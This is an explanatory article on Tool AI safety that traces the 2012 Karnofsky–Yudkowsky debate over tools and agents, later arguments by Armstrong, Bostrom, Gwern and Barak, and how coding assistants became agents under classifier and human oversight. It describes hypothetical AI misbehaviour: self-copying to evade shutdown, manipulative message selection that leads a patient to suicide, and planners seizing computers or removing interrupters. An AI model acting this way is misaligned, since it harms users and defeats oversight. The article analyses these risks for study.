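# Tool AI safety: how narrow, human-directed AI systems fail, and how their risks differ from those of general agents

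## What separates a tool from an agent, and a narrow system from a general one

Tool AI gives a person information or a proposal, and the person decides what to do with it. A program that lists flights to Lisbon is one example. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps to reach a goal, such as a program that picks a flight, pays for it and rebooks when the airline cancels. According to the web forum LessWrong, the term "tool AI" was coined by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Writers on AI safety have disagreed since then about whether building tools instead of agents would avoid the worst risks.

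Hospitals, carmakers and drug companies already use AI systems built for a single job. Some of these systems only advise and others act, and many of their failures have little to do with the fear of a machine pursuing its own goals. Tool AI safety covers both the proposal to build tools and the record of how limited systems fail.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that researchers still have no widely accepted definition of "AI agent", and compared the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and its own use of tools. A system can meet one definition without meeting the other, because OpenAI's is about who does the work and Anthropic's is about who decides how to do it. The word "tool" is also confusing,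 because engineers use it for the functions an agent can call on, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, so a "tool-using" AI is usually an agent and seldom Tool AI.

### Scope, action and control

Asking whether a system is a tool or an agent combines three different questions: how wide its scope is, whether it advises or acts, and who sets its goal and the steps to reach it.

Scope is the range of tasks a system can do. A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. A general-purpose system can do many unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding it. The boundary is blurry, and some systems could be classified either way. The report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules,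 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other jobs, such as designing peptides. By a stricter standard, it is narrow because it handles only molecules.

Whether a system advises or acts is a separate matter. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "directness of impact" for the degree to which a system affects the world without a person in between. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial program that recommends trades with one that executes them, and a medical program that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. According to *The AI Agent Index* (2025), chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a chatbot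 wrote, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

Tools and agents also differ in who chooses the steps toward a goal. Chan and colleagues use the word "underspecification" for the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. In their example, a researcher reviewing the scientific literature with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the subject, and it finds and selects the papers itself. The researcher still sets the goal but no longer controls the steps. They also point out that running unattended is not enough to make a system an agent, since many factory robots work without an operator but stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

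Control over the steps is a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels, named for the role left to the user, from operator to observer. A "collaborator" plans and works alongside the system and can take over at any point. The system contacts an "approver" only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. An "observer" has an activity log and an emergency off switch.

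The table lists answers to all three questions for six familiar systems. The sepsis alarm is hospital software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The coding agent is a language model that can change and run software.

| System | Scope | Advises or acts | Who sets the goal and the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Narrow | Advises: displays a route | The traveller sets the destination; the software works out the turns; the traveller follows them or doesn't |
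| Sepsis alarm | Narrow | Advises: alerts staff | The hospital sets the goal; doctors and nurses choose the treatment |
| Self-driving car | Narrow | Acts, on public roads | The passenger sets the destination; the software chooses every manoeuvre |
| Go program | Narrow | Acts, inside a board game | The designers set the goal of winning; the software chooses the moves |
| Chatbot | General | Advises: produces text | The user sets the goal with each request and carries out any steps the answer proposes |
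| Coding agent | General | Acts: edits files and runs programs | The user sets the task; the software chooses the steps |

"Narrow" and "tool" are different properties, although people often treat them as going together. The self-driving car and the Go program are narrow, but both act. The chatbot covers nearly any subject, but a person has to carry out whatever it proposes. The route planner's row is the most likely to mislead. Its software chooses every turn, but it counts as Tool AI because it only displays the route. A coding agent may look narrow because it does one kind of work, but the language model inside it is general-purpose, and Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude Code among general-purpose systems.

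Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found a similar pattern when they scored four real systems from 0 to 5 on several scales. Three of the scales are autonomy, generality and efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Waymo's driverless car scored 4 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, but only 2 for generality. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, scored 3 for autonomy, 1 for generality and 1 for efficacy, since its moves change nothing outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022, scored 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model scored with tools such as control of a web browser, also got 3 for generality, but was a point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on both autonomy and efficacy. These scores are judgements, not measurements, and current models are far more capable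 than either chatbot. The comparison between the two still shows that a system can gain the power to act while its scope stays roughly the same.

The words "tool" and "agent" have different meanings in a philosophical dispute about AI. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, responds that all AI is a tool, because agency requires forethought and intention, which machines lack. A driverless taxi is a tool in Margaryan's sense but an agent in the engineering sense, which does not depend on whether it has a mind.

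### Degrees of agency

Since most of these properties vary by degree, several groups have given up on a yes-or-no test for agents. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems, and propose describing a system by its degree of "agenticness". This has four components: how well the system adapts, how complex the goals it can reach are, how complex the environments it can work in are, and how little direct supervision it needs.

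- *Goal complexity* is how hard the goal would be for a person to achieve, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both programming and law ranks above one that can only sort texts into "programming" and "law".
- *Environmental complexity* is how complicated the settings are in which the system still succeeds: whether they span several fields, involve many parties, stretch over long periods or call for several outside tools. A program that plays every board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess.
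- *Adaptability* is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Customer-service software that follows fixed rules ranks below a human representative, who can deal with a request nobody foresaw.
- *Independent execution* is how far the system can reliably reach its goals without people stepping in. A car that drives itself in certain circumstances ranks above one that needs a driver throughout.

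A developer can increase these properties one at a time. Shavit and colleagues mention that giving a language model the ability to run code helps with independent execution, and that web browsing helps with adaptability. They generally picture agentic systems as pursuing goals that people have defined, so a system can be highly agentic without choosing its own goals.

The scheme has a weakness as a way to tell tools from agents. It treats agenticness as conceptually distinct from generality, yet goal complexity includes the range of goals and environmental complexity includes the number of fields, so a system with wider scope will tend to score higher on both. A chatbot that learned medicine on top of law would gain in goal complexity without taking a single action. Only independent execution comes close to the difference between advising and acting. The scheme is therefore better for comparing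 agents than for deciding whether a system's output still has to go through a person before it affects the world.

### How harm comes about

An accident is harm that neither the designer nor the user intended. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which a chatbot told of a nonexistent discount fare for bereaved passengers. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a system that works as designed, for example when a fraudster uses a language model to write convincing scam letters. Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose and the operators cannot stop it. An example would be an agent that copied itself to outside computers, so that switching off the original would not stop it.

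Accidents and misuse can happen with any system in the table, including the route planner. Loss of control, by definition, requires a system that pursues a goal. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described loss of control as a hypothesised scenario, and reported that some experts find it implausible while others think it could end in human extinction.

Some risks don't fit these categories. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes the chance that AI will destabilise nuclear deterrence, which could happen without any malfunction or malicious user. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat accidents as an amplifier that makes misuse and every other risk more likely and more severe, rather than as a separate category.

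Accidents with AI often begin with a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. An image classifier may mislabel a familiar object because the lighting or background has changed. In an agent, a shift can misdirect a whole series of actions. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent could still navigate the game, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location.

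Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under the conditions in which people use it. The word covers more than a success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) splits it into four parts, which it derives from safety-critical engineering:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs under identical conditions give the same result;
- robustness, or whether performance declines gently or collapses when conditions change;
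- predictability, or whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how severe the consequences are when it does fail.

The paper also warns that a more capable system is not automatically a more reliable one, so developers have to evaluate reliability separately.

The most important difference for comparing narrow systems with advanced ones is between average and worst-case reliability. Average reliability is the probability that a system correctly handles an input *x* drawn from *D*, the distribution of inputs it receives. If the distribution shifts from *D* to *D′*, a good score on *D* guarantees little, because inputs that used to be rare may have become common. Worst-case reliability is how well the system does on the worst *x* that could reach it, however rare that *x* is.

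A spam filter that errs on one message in 10,000 is very reliable on average. But if a spammer finds one wording that gets through and sends it a million times, the filter fails a million times. The filter hasn't changed, but an opponent now chooses its inputs. Ordinary testing samples typical cases, so it can easily miss such a wording. Very bad inputs can also arise by chance, and high average reliability is little reassurance when one failure can kill somebody.

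### Three claims about Tool AI

The case for treating Tool AI as a separate safety problem depends on three claims, each of which can be tested against particular systems, accidents and laws.

*Narrow tools lack some of the dangers of general agents.* Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, closely link the severe risks of advanced AI to autonomous agents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human*, locates the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. The claim concerns dangers that come with broad scope or with taking action, chiefly loss of control. It would be much less useful in practice if tools could quickly and easily become agents.

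*Narrow tools pose their own dangers, even without goals.* Possible causes include distribution shift, inputs chosen by an opponent, deliberate misuse, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The test is whether real accidents had causes like these, and whether the person who was supposed to decide could have caught the error.

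*Work on those dangers helps only partly with advanced AI.* Published classifications differ on how closely reliability failures are related to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes both as "malfunctions". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates "mistakes" from "misalignment", which roughly means a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It says that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce mistakes, and it directs its own strategy at misuse and misalignment. If loss of control is an extreme kind of malfunction, methods that make a narrow classifier dependable should help a lot with general agents. If it is a different kind of problem, they will help less, and a good safety record on narrow systems could make general agents seem safer than they are.

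## The Google Maps proposal of 2012 and the arguments against it

Karnofsky's proposal came out of a decision about donations. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small charity that worked on the dangers of future AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend it.

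The institute was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It expected an AGI to have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to act to bring about the outcome with the highest score. Its researchers hoped to find a utility function that was safe for humanity, which they called "Friendly". Karnofsky thought this approach was more dangerous than the ordinary way of developing software. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He preferred an AGI that would calculate what to do without acting on the result.

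### Calculating an action without taking it

Karnofsky based his proposal on Google Maps. The software scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

He described tools and agents as programs with the same first step:

- A tool (1) works out which action *A* would make some quantity *P* as large as possible, given the data *D*, and (2) shows the user that action, its likely effects and other options that scored well.
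- An agent (1) works out the same action *A*, and (2) carries it out.

If the programmers can separate step 1 from step 2, they can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky thought they could nearly always separate the steps, because nearly all existing software allowed it. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each. He also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any, in which case a programmer could always have the system stop after the scoring.

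The proposal depends heavily on that guess. A system trained to turn camera images straight into steering commands may contain no list of scored alternatives to display. Karnofsky accepted that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain into a computer and enhancing it, might rule out a tool mode, but he thought most of those routes would also rule out a Friendly utility function.

He also denied that his tool was an oracle, a highly capable AI confined to answering questions. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either an agent with its own goals that people were trying to contain, or an AI carefully designed to want to be helpful. His tool had no goals. Other writers use the word more broadly. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an oracle could be either a tool that is not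 an agent or an agent that can act only by answering, and the two could look identical to a user.

This is also why Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to mislead anyone on purpose. Google Maps gains nothing when a driver believes it, since its display step only follows instructions for drawing a map. A tool could still misread a question and put the wrong option first. Developers could therefore test a utility function safely by entering it into a tool, reading the recommendation, and discarding the function if the recommendation was appalling.

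Karnofsky answered three objections in advance:

- *An AGI will probably come from a program that rewrites its own code, and such a program will be an agent.* He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.
- *Scoring options takes data, and collecting data is a kind of action.* He replied that the tool would treat its data as fixed and recommend any further collection to a person. Developers could drop some of the human checks once experience showed that the process worked.
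- *People will build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals.* He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore research on Friendliness as well, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

The last reply is effective against the Singularity Institute's argument but does little to support the case for tools, because making it means conceding that some people may want more than advice. The second reply has a similar weakness, because each check that developers drop moves the system a little closer to being an agent.

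### The pseudocode

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) began with a program of two lines, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. Five days later Karnofsky sent a fuller version, which they called the "Google Maps AGI". In simplified notation, it runs:

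```
1  score = build_scoring_rule(user_request)
2  for each action in possible_actions:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      if score(outcome) > best_score:
5          best_score = score(outcome); best_action = action
6  report(best_action)
```

Line 1 turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed the program would understand a request about as well as a person does. For example, someone who asks for the fastest way to the airport doesn't want to drive through a park, so the rule would have to reflect that.

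Line 2 goes through a fixed list of possible actions, one at a time.

Line 3 predicts what would happen if the user took the action. The data are also fixed, but there are more than any person could process. Karnofsky thought prediction was the only function that had to exceed what people and computers could already do. He imagined that researchers would work out how people make predictions and run the same method on much better hardware.

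Lines 4 and 5 score the predicted outcome and keep the action if its score is the highest so far. After evaluating the last action, the program holds the *A* with the highest score(predict(*A*, *D*)).

Line 6 shows the user that action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

No line of the program sends an order, buys anything or changes the program itself. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn chose the prediction function. He compared it to a rug with all the problems swept under it, because if the program really was an AGI, that single word of code had to handle any problem an AGI could handle. He asked what would guarantee that the effort to answer a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, had no harmful side effects, such as taking over more computers. Karnofsky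 replied that people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them whenever they compare options, and he didn't see how a formula applied to stored data would start interfering with the world.

Tallinn also pointed out that the tool could easily be turned into an agent. Someone could write a "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and carries it out. In his example, the program keeps querying the tool for what data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add. He had argued earlier that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they connect it to the car, which he said was neither easy nor tempting for a reasonable person. Driverless taxis now follow routes planned by software, so some people evidently did find such a connection tempting.

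Karnofsky called the tool "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a runaway program, but he thought it would be safe with well-meaning users who let others keep them in check. His proposal was therefore a defence against loss of control, but it did not reduce the risk of misuse.

In the end, Tallinn put the chance at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind with no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make another kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought the first AGI was by far most likely to be a tool, because almost all software already was.

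### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, wrote the institute's response to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He counted four "magical" components in the pseudocode, meaning parts whose workings nobody had yet described: understanding the user's wish, modelling the world, planning, and explaining the plan. He argued that a safe tool would take much the same research as a safe agent, since both need the first three parts and a tool also needs the fourth. He didn't argue that a tool was impossible or a bad idea.

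In line 2 of the pseudocode, the planner tries every possible action. If a plan has ten steps with 100 options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Google Maps doesn't try every route. Yudkowsky said he would build such a program on A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising partial routes first, and switch to a faster variant if necessary. That variant guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best one, so the route it finds depends partly on the details of the search. For the same reason, people who have approved an AGI's goal still can't be sure what kind of plan it will produce.

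Explaining a recommendation is harder. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could advise a player to move a pawn, but the full explanation would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Yudkowsky also imagined a tool that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when nobody can confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. A laboratory could test the protein, but a plan for reforming an economy would be harder to test.

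An obvious remedy is to require plans that the user can understand, but the program then has to choose its words by their effect on the user, and the result depends on which effect it aims for. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

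Other aims fail in other ways. A program that picks whatever message leads to the best result may tell the user something false that happens to make them act well. A program that picks the message that makes the user happiest may talk them into taking drugs.

I think of this as the most important objection to the pseudocode

It changes what line 6 does. A program that picks the message with the best predicted effect and then sends it follows the same two steps as Karnofsky's agent, with messages as its actions.

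Karnofsky answered in the comments that the display need not work this way. One fixed procedure could print the plan and another could answer questions about its effects, and neither would be trying to achieve anything. Developers would read the output, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and carry out the plans by other means. He illustrated this with AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's plans are bare output signals and that its model of the world may use concepts no person would recognise, so a reader would learn nothing from the printed plans.

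He added that answering even a simple question about a plan's effects requires knowing what people care about. A plan to free up storage space might overwrite everyone's music collection. A program that doesn't know people value music may leave this effect out, and it can't avoid the problem by listing every effect because it would never finish.

Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps had already overcome a version of this problem by presenting its results as a map anyone can read, rather than a dump of calculations nobody could follow. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had good ways of finding out.

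A fixed display removes the incentive to mislead, and it works well for routes because drivers care about a few known things, such as time and distance. It is much less useful for a tool that answers questions on any subject. Today's chatbots don't have a fixed display in Karnofsky's sense, since developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. The essayist Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that raters are easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers. Such training can therefore favour answers that merely sound right, even without superhuman planning.

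Yudkowsky also disputed that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval. Such programs far outnumber the ones that wait for a user's decision, but people overlook them.

### Plans that nobody intended

Even a plan that the user understands could turn the tool into an agent. Stuart Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, imagined asking a tool for the best way to reach a goal with its owner's resources, such as money, energy and influence. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might not include this step explicitly. The change could be a side effect, or the plan could lead the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

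Despite the title, the tool doesn't have to want anything. It only has to rank plans, and creating an agent has to rank highest. One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent, because an agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Another objection was that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the way to Timbuktu. That is true, but Google Maps can only choose among roads. Armstrong's argument assumes a tool that can consider itself as a means to an end, and an owner who accepts the plan. He agreed that the real question was how far such a simple example applies to real systems.

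In passages of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, Bostrom worries about software that searches for plans. A programmer specifies what counts as success and lets the software find a way to achieve it. If the search is powerful enough, the software may also plan the search itself, including where to look first, what data to gather, and how to use the available computers. Acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt would make success more likely. If the software acts on that plan, the catastrophe happens before the user has an answer to approve or reject. Bostrom concludes that if powerful tools will behave like agents anyway, it would be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see what it is aiming for.

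This is a more serious challenge to Karnofsky than Armstrong's, because it bypasses the person. But it needs the extra assumption that the search can affect the outside world while it runs, and the pseudocode gives it no way to do that. A contributor to *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, from the same reading group, was fairly sure that no agent would emerge inside an ordinary constraint solver, a program that finds solutions satisfying a list of conditions. That seems right for present constraint solvers, but it is less reassuring about a system that writes and runs its own programs to find an answer.

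### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern accepts many of these worries but gives two further reasons to doubt that tools will last. The first is economic. People want results, and advice is a step toward them. A driver wants to be at the destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Having a person approve every action also slows the process down.

The slowdown follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job gets *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job gets 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a job takes 10 minutes of machine work and 5 minutes of human review, so *p* is 10/15, or two thirds. Speeding up the machine work can never make the whole job more than three times faster, because the 5 minutes of review remain.

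| Machine speed | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.5 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 6 minutes | 1 minute | 6 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 5.1 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 51 times faster |

The reviewer takes 5 minutes in every row, but the gain from dropping the review rises from 1.5 times to 51 times as the machines improve.

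A company can soften this by hiring more reviewers, which lets it finish more jobs a day, although each job still takes as long. It can also review only one job in ten, which cuts the average review time to half a minute, but the system then acts without approval on the other nine.

Human review can also make results worse. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, mistakes by the human partner were deciding more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for machines, though, since the rules are fixed and everyone agrees on who won.

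Gwern's example of speed shutting people out is Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm whose automated system for sending orders to stock exchanges malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused an old setting that switched it on. The function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

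The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

No person could have approved 1,500 trades a second, so the case supports Gwern on that point. But Knight's staff had days to check the installation, and the SEC found that a simple second check could have prevented the whole event. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them because the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts. Its main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen and could not stop orders. While the trades continued, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.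 The SEC also criticised the lack of automatic limits, which could have cut the losses without anyone approving individual trades.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better when it can choose what to do. His short proof is that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action except to communicate, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

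A program can get better data by choosing what to measure. Suppose it has to find a material's melting point, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within ε. If it learns from random measurements, the number it needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If it chooses each measurement, it can repeatedly test the midpoint and discard half the range, which takes about log₂(1/ε) measurements. For an error of one thousandth, that is about ten measurements instead of roughly a thousand. Gwern cites a survey of this technique, called active learning, that describes the same improvement on a simple problem.

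Other tasks are nearly impossible to learn from passive data. A record of a robot arm's random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program would have no successes to learn from. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can improve. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that expert data leave out the situations that experts avoid, so a tool trained on such data may fail badly as soon as it leaves routine use.

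These examples support a narrower conclusion than Gwern draws. Many of his "actions", such as deciding which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a question, happen inside the computer. A system can do this and still only advise a person. AlphaGo learned by playing, but it could show its top-ranked move to a human player, who would then decide what to play. Gwern's argument is strongest where useful information comes only from acting in the world, as with the robot arm.

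Gwern also doubts that Google Maps was ever a good example of a tool. Google presumably runs constant experiments to increase its use, drivers follow its directions, and their journeys change the traffic it measures. He calls it a "secret agent". This description fits the company, software and drivers together better than the program that displays a route, and each driver can still ignore the directions. YouTube's recommendations are a clearer case. They are only suggestions, but YouTube began to choose them by their later effects on viewers, using reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good results. A researcher on the project said in 2019, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". Yudkowsky had a similar worry about choosing a message for its effect.

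### Barak's reply, and Karnofsky's change of mind

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents and that humans need not always stay in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. He thinks separate components may specialise in prediction and action, because training a model to predict a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. By his account, 99.9% of the computation used to train GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, went into learning to predict the next piece of text. A light "adapter" on top turned the result into a chatbot. On this view, most of the computation goes into a large predictor that is not an agent, and any agent is a small addition to it.

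If Barak is right, Gwern's claim that tools must be less intelligent is much weaker. But tools may not stay tools. A light adapter, much like Tallinn's master program, is easy to build, and companies have since turned language models that suggested code into agents that write and run it. The 99.9% figure also applies to one generation of models, and developers can choose to spend more on training by trial and error.

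Karnofsky himself became less confident in the proposal. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once expected AI experts to have good reasons for ignoring the institute's warnings, and had thought the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate for such a reason. He came to believe that there was no established field of experts on the subject. His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his technical reasons. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reached its answer. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but considered it more likely than before to prove infeasible. He now works on safety policy at the AI company Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer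 Thinking.

### Which arguments need superhuman planning

Armstrong's and Bostrom's arguments both depend on a planner far more capable than a route finder. It has to understand that it is itself a resource, or that people might interrupt it, and find ways to use those facts. Tallinn's fear of side effects from a hard question depends on similar abilities. A hospital that buys software to read mammograms therefore has no reason to worry about these risks.

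Only some of the failures in Yudkowsky's reply require an advanced system. To work out that a grim prophecy would be the easiest cure, a system would need a detailed model of its user. But a tool of ordinary ability can misread a request, settle for a mediocre plan or give an answer its user can't check.

The argument from Amdahl's law does not depend on the system being intelligent. Knight's system was conventional software running an obsolete function, and people still could not keep up with it. Tallinn's master program does not require intelligence either, because anyone can attach one to a tool whose output another program can read. Gwern's argument about learning depends partly on capability. Choosing what to measure helps even a simple program, but the claim that the best agents will always be more intelligent is about the most capable systems.

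## Coding assistants that became agents

Coding assistants have already made the change from tool to agent that Karnofsky and his critics argued about. In 2021 they suggested how to finish a line of code, and by 2026 they could edit files and run programs for hours without asking anyone. OpenAI gave the name Codex to both the model behind the early suggestions and the agent it released four years later.

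### From finishing a line to finishing a job

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in 2021, which ran on the first Codex. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested the next line or few lines, and the programmer pressed a key to accept the suggestion or kept typing to dismiss it. The programmer made every decision except how to word the suggestions.

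With ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, a programmer could describe a problem in plain English and get back a complete function, or paste in an error message and ask what had gone wrong. This left the choice of method to ChatGPT, at least for that piece of the program. The programmer still had to decide where the code belonged, copy it there and run it, so bad code had no effect until then.

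The second Codex came out in April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code appeared the same year. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of how people use Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe how using it differs from chat. The user delegates a job with several steps, and the system inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes documents. The system now also chooses the steps and their order. When a test fails, for example, it reads the error and decides what to try next.

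By default, Claude Code asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file, so the user decided whether to allow each step. In that mode it is still close to Tool AI. Unlike Copilot users, however, Claude Code users may have to approve or reject hundreds of steps a day that they did not choose.

Software is starting to make that decision too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on three of its subscription plans would start without permission prompts. A second AI program checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

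### Who decides what in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured how users and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, held by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The study distinguished planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

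On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each message from a user set off about ten actions by the agent, and sometimes more than a hundred.

People who knew their subject delegated more. A message from a novice typically led to about five actions, and a message from an expert to about twelve. The experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so heavy delegation doesn't necessarily mean that users don't understand the work.

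The percentages depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. They also leave out sessions with no person taking part, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of use, so the machine's share of all decisions is probably higher than these averages.

### How people use their power to approve

Two sets of Anthropic figures show what users do with permission prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. "Full auto-approve" means the agent runs without any manual approval. A "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The figures on prompts and plans come from the August announcement, which doesn't give the number of prompts they are based on.

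| What Anthropic measured | Among whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | Users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% |
| Sessions with full auto-approve | Users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | Users with around 10 sessions | 5% |
| Turns the user interrupted | More experienced users | About 9% |
| Permission prompts approved | Claude Code users | 97% |
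| Plans rejected | Claude Code users | 39% |
| Sessions started with prompts bypassed | Interactive sessions | 25% |

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Anthropic thinks this shows that they have moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, although many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

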